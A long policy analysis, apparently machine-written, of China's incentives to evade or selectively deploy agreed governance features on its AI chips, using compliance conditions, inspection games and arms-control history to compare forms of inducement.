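# China's incentives to evade or selectively deploy agreed features on its AI chips

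## What China would agree to, and three ways to keep chips outside the agreement

AI chips are processors that do the calculations for training and running AI models. A large model needs thousands of chips working together, and only a few companies can produce them, so governments that want to monitor or restrain AI development have focused first on chips. One tool is the governance feature, a function in a chip that lets an outside party check or limit something about it, such as its location, identity or use. Most published proposals are for chips designed by American companies. Features on those chips would not affect China's own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, the best known.

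A bargain could cover Chinese-made chips. China would put agreed features on them, and the United States, perhaps with allies, would give something in return. The worry is that Beijing would collect the benefits while keeping some chips outside the rules. No such bargain exists as of December 2026, so any account of how China would behave under one is an inference from its interests and its conduct elsewhere.

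### From design to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, a set of files specifying where billions of transistors go. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to make them. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers over a period of months. Each wafer is then cut into individual chips, called dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield.

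To turn a working die into a usable AI chip, a packaging plant mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it working. A shortage of HBM can limit output even when dies are plentiful. Other factories put the packaged chips on boards and the boards in servers, and a data centre links thousands of servers through a fast network. Inspectors can count or measure something at every stage: wafers, working dies, memory stacks, servers, and the power a building draws.

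*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. The paper sees this as an advantage, since rules for so few chips would barely affect the rest of the industry. But it is a problem for inspectors, because a batch of AI chips large enough to matter would still be a tiny share of a national chip industry's output.

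### What a governance feature does

Most of the other functions depend on attestation, a signed statement that a chip produces about itself and that an outside party can check. The maker places a secret key inside the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. Later, a verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software that controls it, signs the fingerprint together with the random number, and sends the result back. If the signature matches the public key, the verifier knows that the reply is new and came from a device holding the secret key, and knows which software the chip reported. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that much of this already exists in commercial products. Google, for example, uses such functions to check remotely that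 nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

Location checking also times the chip's reply to a challenge sent from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes time *t* puts the chip at a distance of at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres, or about 400 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light travels more slowly. The chip's holder can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless the key has been extracted from the chip and a device closer to the server is using it to reply. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats location checking as a key proposal for enforcing US export controls against large-scale smuggling.

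A feature can also limit a chip. CNAS describes an operating licence, in which a security module on the chip blocks it from working without a licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the key periodically and can stop the chip by refusing to renew it.

These protections are weaker against an owner who wants to defeat them. CNAS says commercial versions typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and it estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. As an intermediate step, it suggested making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent mark. This could be enough where someone can occasionally inspect the chips in person. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against attackers as capable as states among the open problems.

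Chinese chips pose a harder problem than the one these proposals address. CNAS could assume that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. With an exported Nvidia chip, an American company designs the feature and installs the key, and the suspect is whoever holds the chip. With an Ascend, Huawei would design the feature, a Chinese fab would build it and a Chinese customer would hold it, all under Beijing's jurisdiction. Unless the outside party helped check the design and record the keys at the factory, it would be relying on signatures from the side it wants to check. An attestation also covers only the chip that produced it. A chip without the feature sends no attestation, and an outside party that does not know the chip exists will not notice that one is missing.

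### The exchange

CNAS proposed a version of the exchange for American firms, in which the US Commerce Department would promise them access to export markets if they built specified security features into their chips. In a similar bargain with China, the United States could offer HBM, chipmaking equipment, licensed American chips or market access for Chinese products in return for compliance. Washington also has a reason to consider such a bargain. O'Gara and colleagues argue that regulators who could reliably monitor what chips do would have less need to keep them from adversaries, though they add that rolling back export controls might require extremely high confidence.

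The agreement would need at least a declaration of China's relevant fabs, production lines and output; a specification of the feature; and some right for the other side to check both. A chip is declared if China reports it and undeclared if it does not. A chip is ungoverned if it lacks the agreed feature or if somebody has disabled the feature. Declared chips can still be ungoverned, so a correct count is not enough to establish whether China is complying.

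### Undeclared lines, hidden fabs and missing features

China could declare a fab but leave out some of its production lines. This is plausible because the same manufacturing process can make both phone processors and AI dies. It needs no new building and could start quickly, but China would give up whatever the undeclared lines would otherwise have produced, and would also need undeclared HBM and packaging. The fab's own records are the most likely to expose the omission, since wafers going in should match chips coming out, although low yield could innocently explain some of the missing dies.

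Hiding fab capacity from the other party, whether an entire plant or an extension to one, is a bigger undertaking. An advanced fab costs billions of dollars and needs a steady supply of power, very pure water and specialised staff. It also needs machines that China cannot freely buy, so equipping a hidden fab would leave fewer for declared ones. Beijing would gain a source of chips that keeps running if the agreement collapses, but it could not explain the fab as a clerical error if the other side found it.

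The cheapest way to evade the agreement is selective deployment, which means putting the agreed feature on some chips, such as exported or civilian ones, and leaving it off or inactive on others. China's declared totals would be accurate, but some of the chips would not do what it promised. This takes no extra wafers, memory or floor space. However, because the chips are declared, an inspector with the right to pick any of them for testing could find one without the feature. A designer might instead weaken the feature on every chip, so that it passes tests but fails when the owner wishes. Sampling would be less likely to reveal that, but a single discovery would discredit the whole product line.

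The agreement might allow some selective deployment. Neither country is likely to open its military computers to the other, so negotiators could well exempt them. The United States would then have to know how many chips the exemption covers, because without a limit it could cover any number.

### What ungoverned chips would be worth to Beijing

Military secrecy is the motive that requires the least bad faith, because Chinese planners would want to hide some chips from foreign view even if they didn't intend to use the deal to gain an edge in AI. A feature that reports a chip's location would also reveal the location of any military data centre that houses it, and a feature that reports use could expose what the armed forces are working on. Selective deployment suits this purpose well, and China would not need to leave the features off many chips.

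Ungoverned chips would also be insurance for China. The United States might withdraw the inducements after a change of president or a crisis over Taiwan. If the agreed feature included an operating licence, the United States might also be able to shut down governed chips. A reserve of chips without the feature would keep working, and a hidden fab would replenish it.

A secret lead in AI capability is the most alarming advantage a country could gain from hidden chips, and the hardest to get. If the agreement limited the size of training runs, or let each side see the other's, a country with enough ungoverned chips could train a more capable system unobserved while its rival held back. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A hidden batch of 5,000 could run existing models for a military command but would do little for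 a secret attempt at the frontier. More efficient training methods would reduce the number of chips needed. Still, how many chips inspectors miss matters as much as whether they miss any, and a verification system too coarse to find 5,000 chips might be good enough to rule out a secret lead.

Beijing would weigh these gains against the loss of the inducements if the other side found out, and against drawbacks that would exist even if nobody did. Companies could not openly sell or rent out the hidden chips, and the state would have to run them in places that do not attract attention. O'Gara and colleagues describe how developers who suspect their competitors of breaking the rules may race ahead themselves. If China cheated as insurance against an American withdrawal, suspicion of that cheating could therefore cause the United States to withdraw.

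### Beijing's distrust, and cheating without orders

China's internet regulator has treated tracking and remote shutdown features on American chips as a security concern. On July 31, 2025, the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions on exported chips, and that American experts had claimed the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

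The accusation suited a government that wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is weak evidence of what officials privately believed. Still, the fear behind it is reasonable. CNAS insists that governance features require neither secret monitoring nor backdoors. Yet O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating smuggled chips in countries under export controls as one possible use of location data, and to Beijing, a remote switch controlled by Americans looks much like a backdoor. Features designed by Huawei would ease the worry about hidden functions, but not the worry about what the agreed functions let foreigners see. This distrust makes ungoverned chips more attractive to a government that otherwise means to comply.

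Violations might also happen without Beijing's approval. A chip company that is short of AI dies could understate its output to keep more of them for favoured customers, and a data centre operator might disable a feature that slows its machines or that its clients dislike. City governments hold stakes in several of SMIC's fabs and depend on them for jobs and tax revenue, which gives local officials a reason to ignore violations. An inspector who finds 2,000 ungoverned chips in a provincial data centre will often be unable to tell whether Beijing gave the order. Punishing China for such a violation could end an agreement that its leaders were keeping, but excusing it would let them use the same defence next time. The agreement would have to hold Beijing responsible for policing its own firms and for how it responds when shown a violation.

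### Where matters stand in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about an agreement on chip features. When officials from both countries met in New York in September, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. They are also the most likely source of inducements for a bargain over chip features.

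Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month produced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term both leaders agreed to use for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a position that would be hard to reconcile with an inspection system for chips.

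The United States and China have no agreement that covers features on Chinese chips. Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department released a new rule to close a loophole in its AI chip controls. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) described the rule as the first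 policy response to a scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Congress, meanwhile, is close to requiring checks on American chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make companies track their most advanced AI chips after export or check the stocks that customers hold abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill might not put a feature on any chip, because periodic on-site audits would count as a security mechanism under a definition quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems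 With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a layperson's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman objects that audits on a predictable schedule let the owner move incriminating items before the auditors arrive, and the objection would apply equally to inspections in China.

Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that the text of the defence package could appear within days, so the act is not yet law. By July, Beijing had already denounced the push to put chip curbs in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

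The companion bills may matter more for a bargain with China. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Advanced chips and the machines to make them are among the things China would most want in exchange for governance features. If the bills pass as Faisal describes them, an American president would have less freedom to offer either.

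## What game theory says about when cheating pays

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can help work out which quantities affect whether Beijing would cheat on a chip bargain, and how much of one would make up for a shortage of another. It cannot predict whether Beijing would cheat, because nobody has measured how much China would value hidden chips or the bargain's inducements.

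### The compliance condition

Suppose the bargain is worth *v* a year to China for as long as it appears to comply. Hidden capacity, such as an undeclared production line, would add *b* a year. Each year, inspectors have a probability *p* of finding it, and if they do, China loses both *v* and *b* from the next year on. China values a benefit next year at a fraction *d* of the same benefit now. This fraction is close to 1 for a patient government and lower for one that is impatient or doubts that the bargain will last.

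If China complies every year, it gets *v* now, *dv* from next year, *d*²*v* from the year after, and so on, which adds up to *v*/(1 − *d*).

If it cheats, it gets *v* + *b* this year. Next year it is in the same position again with probability 1 − *p*, and has nothing with probability *p*. Writing *C* for the total value of cheating,

*C* = *v* + *b* + *d*(1 − *p*)*C*, so *C* = (*v* + *b*)/(1 − *d* + *dp*).

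Compliance is at least as good as cheating when *v*/(1 − *d*) ≥ (*v* + *b*)/(1 − *d* + *dp*). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

*b*/*v* ≤ *dp*/(1 − *d*).

One more year of cheating gains *b* but carries a probability *p* of losing all future benefits of the bargain, which are worth *dv*/(1 − *d*) today.

With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.9, so cheating pays only if the hidden capacity is worth more than 90% of the inducements. If *p* falls to 0.03, the threshold drops to 0.27. If *p* stays at 0.10 but *d* falls to 0.7, it drops to 0.23. Doubts about whether the bargain will last can therefore increase the incentive to cheat as much as poor inspections do. China's *d* would fall from 0.9 to 0.7 if China saw about a 22% chance each year that the United States would walk away for reasons of its own.

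The derivation is generous to compliance in assuming that China loses the hidden capacity when inspectors find it. Chips do not stop working when somebody discovers them, and if the agreement collapses, China can use them openly. If China loses *v* but keeps *b*, the threshold becomes *dp*/(1 − *d* + *dp*), which is lower:

| *d* | *p* | Highest *b*/*v* if China loses the hidden capacity | Highest *b*/*v* if China keeps it |
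|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If China keeps the chips after inspectors find them, even certain detection (*p* = 1) only raises the threshold to *d*. Hidden capacity worth more than the inducements would still be worth building. Negotiators would then have to offer more or find a way to make China give up the chips.

### Gains that grow, or that could be decisive

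A hidden fab would add chips every year, so *b* would probably grow. With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.10 again, and China losing everything on discovery, compliance pays if a constant *b* is below 0.9 of *v*. If *b* grows by 10% a year while the fab stays hidden, it has to start below 0.52 of *v*, and at 20% growth it has to start below 0.13. Above about 23%, no starting value is low enough, because the gain grows faster than impatience and the risk of discovery shrink it. No hidden programme could grow that fast forever, and a larger one would be easier to find. But a bargain that deters China from hiding a fixed stock of chips might not deter it from starting a production line that it expects to expand.

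A secret lead in AI is different again, since China might need to succeed only once. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled this kind of cheating. A state that secretly arms has some chance *s* of succeeding in each period, after which the other side has to live with the result. Leaving out the cost of arming, their condition for compliance is

[*s* + *p*(1 − *s*)]*V* ≥ *sX*,

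where *V* is everything the state would lose if the deal ended, and *X* is what success would be worth compared with getting caught. With *d* = 0.9, *V* is 10 years' worth of benefits. If a secret project had a 5% chance of success each year and inspectors a 10% chance of finding it, China would comply as long as success was worth less than about 29 years of benefits. With a 3% chance of detection, the limit would be about 16 years. With certain detection it would be 200.

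A government that thought a secret lead would settle its rivalry with the United States might put *X* above any of these. Yet Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections have no military side effects, a deal is possible however great the temptation to cheat. *X* measures the gain from cheating successfully over getting caught, and a state that gets caught goes back to arming openly, as it would have done without a deal. If the other side sees every violation immediately, cheating gains nothing over refusing to sign. If detection is slower, the cheater gets a head start while its rival holds back, and inspections have to limit the value of that head start.

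False alarms also make compliance less attractive. Suppose that each year inspectors have a probability *f* of wrongly accusing a compliant China and ending the bargain. The threshold becomes *d*(*p* − *f*)/(1 − *d* + *df*). With *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.10, a 2% false-alarm rate lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.61, and a 5% rate lowers it to 0.31. False alarms are a practical problem in the chip industry because low yield can look like diversion.

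Inspectors can avoid false alarms by demanding more evidence, but then they miss more violations. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, analyzed this trade-off at the Livermore weapons laboratory. They set the value to the inspected state of undetected evasion at 1 and of a false accusation at 0. If accepted compliance is worth 0.8 on that scale and getting caught 0.1, inspectors who never make false accusations need to catch only 22% of violations to deter them. If they accuse 30% of compliant states, they need to catch 49%. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes better instruments or more access.

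### The inspection game

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but inspectors decide how often to look, and China would take that decision into account. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed this problem for arms control in 1962, and Michael Maschler extended his work in 1966. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that followed. The basic game gives each side two choices. The table below uses invented payoffs, with the American payoff first in each cell and the Chinese payoff second. Both are measured against a year in which nobody cheats and nobody inspects.

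| | China complies | China violates |
|---|---|---|
| **US inspects** | −1, 0 | −5, −4 |
| **US does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

The United States loses 1, in money and friction, when it carries out an inspection. It loses 5 if it catches a violation, because the agreement has failed, and 10 if it misses one. China gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if inspectors catch it.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the United States always inspects, China complies, and inspecting is a waste. If the United States then stops inspecting, China violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change on its own, is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities. The United States inspects one time in five, which makes China's expected gain from violating zero. China violates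 one time in six, which makes the United States do equally well whether it inspects or not.

If China's penalty rises from 4 to 9, China still violates one time in six, but the United States inspects one time in ten instead of one in five. China's equilibrium violation rate must leave the United States indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends only on American payoffs, which have not changed. The heavier penalty lets the United States inspect less while keeping violation unprofitable, and in this equilibrium it does, which offsets the extra deterrence.

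Larger rewards can fail to reduce violations for the same reason. If China receives benefits unless inspectors catch it cheating, losing them acts as another penalty. More generous benefits would then lead to fewer inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged. A reward that the United States pays only after an inspection finds compliance is worse, because it makes inspecting a compliant China more expensive. If the reward costs the United States 1, each such inspection costs it 2 instead of 1, and the violation rate rises from one in six to two in seven. Economists have tested predictions like these in laboratories, but the predictions alone are good reason not to assume that a bigger inducement will produce more compliance.

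The inspector can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If the United States announces that it will inspect slightly more than one time in five, and China believes it, violating has a negative expected value and China complies. The American payoff improves from about −1.67 in the mixed equilibrium to about −0.2, the cost of the inspections, and China is no worse off. Commitment also makes heavier penalties and larger rewards useful again. With a penalty of 9, for example, a promise to inspect just over one time in ten is enough. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that this advantage, known as inspector leadership, also holds over many periods, and *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the idea to cases where false alarms are possible.

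A promise to keep inspecting is hard to honour once China complies, because inspections then look like a waste of money. A budget committee that sees ten years of clean reports will be tempted to cut the programme, and if Beijing expects that, the promise will no longer deter cheating. Writing the inspection rate into the agreement, with a random draw that both sides can check, would make it harder to skip inspections quietly.

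A fixed quota of inspections creates a further problem. In the version of the game that Dresher studied and von Stengel extended, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side can count them. If the United States had one inspection a year, and the penalty for a violation equalled the gain, its best plan would be to inspect with probability 1/13 in each of the first eleven months and 2/13 in the last. The last month gets more weight because an early inspection leaves the rest of the year unguarded. Even when the inspector can commit to a plan, China complies only while inspections remain, and then violates in every remaining period in which it has something to gain. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency, so that there is never a last inspection. He also finds that if the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, the inspector's best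 schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so inspectors can follow it without knowing what they have missed.

### When detection does not lead to punishment

In all of these calculations, discovery ends the benefits of cheating. The strategist Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which is the subject of Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The injured country may not want to endanger long-term policies that matter more to it than one violation, world opinion forgets quickly, and a violator can plan in advance how to discourage or absorb a response.

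In the compliance condition, *p* should be the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that someone responds. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a violation each year, but Washington responds only half the time, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

Iklé also distinguished responses that restore the military balance from those that punish. If the injured side only restores the balance, the violator's attitude is "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it ends up no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. He thought deterrence required a visible readiness to go further, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. In the model, if Beijing was sure that cheating would bring an extra penalty worth five years of benefits, the threshold would rise from 0.9 to 1.35.

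A bargain with inducements partly answers this objection. When an agreement only limits both sides, the victim of a violation has to start something costly to respond, such as rearming. If the United States is supplying memory or equipment, it can respond by stopping. However, it could not take back what China had already received, and the companies making the sales would lobby to continue. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American defence think tank, argues that Washington is generally reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

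That is too sweeping a rule. Roberts describes how governments had developed specialised compliance bodies and better-targeted sanctions since 1961, and an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea. But Roberts also identifies two problems that Iklé had not foreseen, and both would affect a chip bargain. American allies had come to doubt Washington's evidence, partly because Washington failed to convince them in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Countries also tend not to help punish violations that don't threaten them. If South Korean memory makers or a Dutch equipment maker supplied the inducements, their governments would also have to be convinced before deliveries stopped.

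### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspection could raise a low *p*, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman explain that inspectors who can tell whether a state is arming may also learn things that would help defeat it. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no level of monitoring works, and the two governments might be unable to reach a deal even if both prefer one to an arms race.

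They tested the idea on three periods. Iraq obstructed UN inspections in the 1990s even though it had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him at the time. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

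Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in the open and which spies could count. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production and inspections would have exposed weaknesses. Britain, for example, did not want France to see how low British stocks of war material were.

In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

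There is good evidence of what officials feared, much of it from their own papers, but weaker evidence that the trade-off decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and other scholars blame the failures on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors in Iraq could have satisfied Washington, while others argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no hidden programme.

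A new advanced fab is like the warships, large and slow to build. An existing line that switches from phone processors to AI dies is more like an aircraft factory, and to check it, inspectors would need production records that SMIC has commercial and military reasons to protect. A governance feature could serve the same purpose as the missile sensor if its attestation confirmed that a chip was following the rules and revealed little else. That would help with declared chips, but inspectors would still have to enter buildings to find undeclared ones, and Beijing's refusal to let them in would be poor evidence that it was hiding anything.

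Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). In the compliance condition, however, uncertainty about Washington lowers *d* and makes cheating more attractive. Both can be true, since a change of leadership could make a bargain possible but also harder to keep.

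### The timing and depth of a deal

China might also prefer to wait for a better deal. Bas and Coe's *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018) models deals to stop a state from developing nuclear weapons. In the model, a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one, and it is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, even though the state then faces the harsher threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects the generous late offer will refuse the early one and continue its programme.

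China's AI chip industry is well past the rudimentary stage but still short of HBM and advanced equipment, which would put it in the middle period, when Bas and Coe expect no deal. The comparison is loose because chip output grows gradually, with no equivalent of a first bomb, and because the alternative to a deal is continued export controls, not an attack. Still, the incentive to hold out for better terms should apply wherever one side offers more as the other's position improves. Uncertainty about progress adds another danger. In a separate model by Bas and Coe, one state sees another's nuclear programme only imperfectly, which can lead to surprise proliferation or a mistaken preventive war.

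The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took a more optimistic view, arguing in the 1990s that states mostly keep their agreements. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time it takes to adjust, and concluded that help and discussion do more good than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had played little part in it. But they argued that states often write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaties were undemanding.

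Most treaties have a small *b*, so almost any *p* is enough to protect them. A bargain that limited what China could do with its best chips would have a much larger *b*, so Washington could learn little from a good record under treaties that are easy to keep. The Chayeses' explanation probably fits some of the violations that would occur, such as those companies or local officials commit without orders from Beijing. That is a reason to give China time to correct a first violation, but not to forgo penalties.

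### Whether China's word matters

A common objection to any AI agreement with Beijing is that China always breaks its word, so it would sign, start a secret project and rely on not getting caught. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, reply that verification and enforcement exist for exactly this case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that assumes neither trusts the other. Each would run its own checks, using intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Penalties would begin with standard measures such as sanctions and could extend to disrupting a violator's AI projects.

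The compliance condition supports the general point because it has no term for honesty. A government that lies whenever it benefits from lying will still comply if *b*/*v* is below the threshold, and an honest government is safer to deal with mainly when *b*/*v* is above it. The record of nuclear agreements is also fairly encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems of each type. But an earlier system that concentrated on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and undeclared fabs and production lines are among the main worries with China.

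A reputation for cheating matters when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in 10% of years if China is cheating and in 2% if it is not. After an alarm, someone who had put the chance of cheating at 10% should raise it to about 36%, and someone who had put it at 50% should raise it to about 83%. The first might ask for another inspection, while the second might end the agreement. If Beijing expects its accusers to start from 50%, it has more to fear from false alarms and less reason to comply.

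MIRI's reply is weaker on enforcement when applied to a bargain over chip features. The draft treaty is meant for governments that see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Leaders who believed that would have little desire to run a secret project and would accept large risks to stop someone else's. Neither side needs to hold that belief to strike a bargain in which China accepts governance features in return for memory chips or market access. Washington would be unlikely to threaten an attack over a few thousand ungoverned chips, and Beijing would know it. The main penalty for cheating would be losing the memory chips or market access, so these would have to be valuable enough to deter cheating by themselves.

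## How the form of the inducement affects cheating, and how a deal compares with a ban

In the compliance condition, the inducement is a steady flow worth *v* a year, but the United States could deliver the same value in many ways. Two packages that China values equally at signing can leave it with very different amounts to lose five years later. Only benefits that China has yet to receive, or that someone can take back, deter cheating.

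A small change to the condition makes this visible. Let *L* be everything China would lose, in today's value, if inspectors caught it this year. Compliance then pays as long as

*b* ≤ *pL*.

For a steady flow, *L* is *dv*/(1 − *d*), which gives the threshold derived earlier. For other forms, *L* changes from year to year.

### Six ways to deliver the same benefit

Suppose every package is worth 10 units to a compliant China at signing, where one unit is the value of a year's steady supply. As before, *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.10. In the milestone package, China receives five equal tranches, two years apart, starting at signing. In the deposit package, China receives everything at signing but leaves assets worth 10 units in a third country for ten years. The assets earn enough interest to keep their value to China constant. The last three columns give the highest yearly gain from cheating at which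 complying is still worthwhile for China, measured just after it receives the first installment.

| Form of inducement | At stake after first payment | Highest *b* | Highest *b* if Washington acts on only half of findings | Highest *b* if Washington has a 20% chance of quitting each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transfer up front | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five milestone tranches | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
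| Metered supply | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Up-front transfer with a deposit | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Market access, judged chip by chip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market access, judged for China as a whole | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Metered supply with automatic suspension | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

If the United States delivers all the goods in a single transfer, any hidden capacity is worth having, however good the inspectors are, because China would lose nothing if they found it. In practice the United States could still deter cheating by threatening to withhold repairs and software updates, but these are a metered supply rather than part of the single transfer.

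An up-front transfer of chipmaking equipment would be the most dangerous form of inducement, since the machines could make ungoverned chips for years. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book arguing against developing superhuman AI, treats chips and equipment differently for this reason. Its members could normally sell each other AI chips, which last only a few years. The notes to the draft advise more caution with equipment, because a country could join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

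Paying in tranches as China meets milestones leaves less to withhold after each payment. The threshold falls from 0.71 after the first payment to 0.24 after the fourth and zero after the fifth, so a patient violator would wait for the last payment before cheating. Milestones also reward things that inspectors can see, such as declaring a fab or registering a batch of keys, and China could meet every one of them honestly while running an undeclared production line. Paying everything at the end would keep the threshold high, but China would then bear the risk that Washington might not pay. If China saw a 20% chance of default each year, a payment due in eight years that would be worth 10 units today if it were certain would be worth only 1.7.

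Metered supply means delivering things that China uses up, such as memory, spare parts and servicing, in small amounts and only after each check. The stake stays at 9 units for as long as the bargain lasts, and a violator keeps only what it has in hand, though it could increase that by stockpiling. A two-year stockpile would lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.73, which is a reason to match deliveries to the rate of use.

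The goods differ in how much they could help a hidden production line. Such a line would need HBM most, so somebody might divert any stack delivered for a declared chip. The supplier could limit this by releasing new stacks only as finished chips appear on the register and attest. Servicing is safer, because an engineer visits a particular machine at a known address. Spare parts fall in between, since a fab could order more than its declared machines need and send the rest elsewhere.

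In theory, a deposit deters cheating best, because the third country could confiscate it whatever China had already received, and China could not use the money to make chips while it was held abroad. But a government with *d* = 0.9 would need 11% interest a year to be indifferent to the wait. With no interest, 10 units due back in ten years are worth 3.5 at signing, so the threshold starts at 0.35 and reaches 0.9 only in the final year. Beijing would also remember that Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022. The threshold falls to zero once China gets its deposit back.

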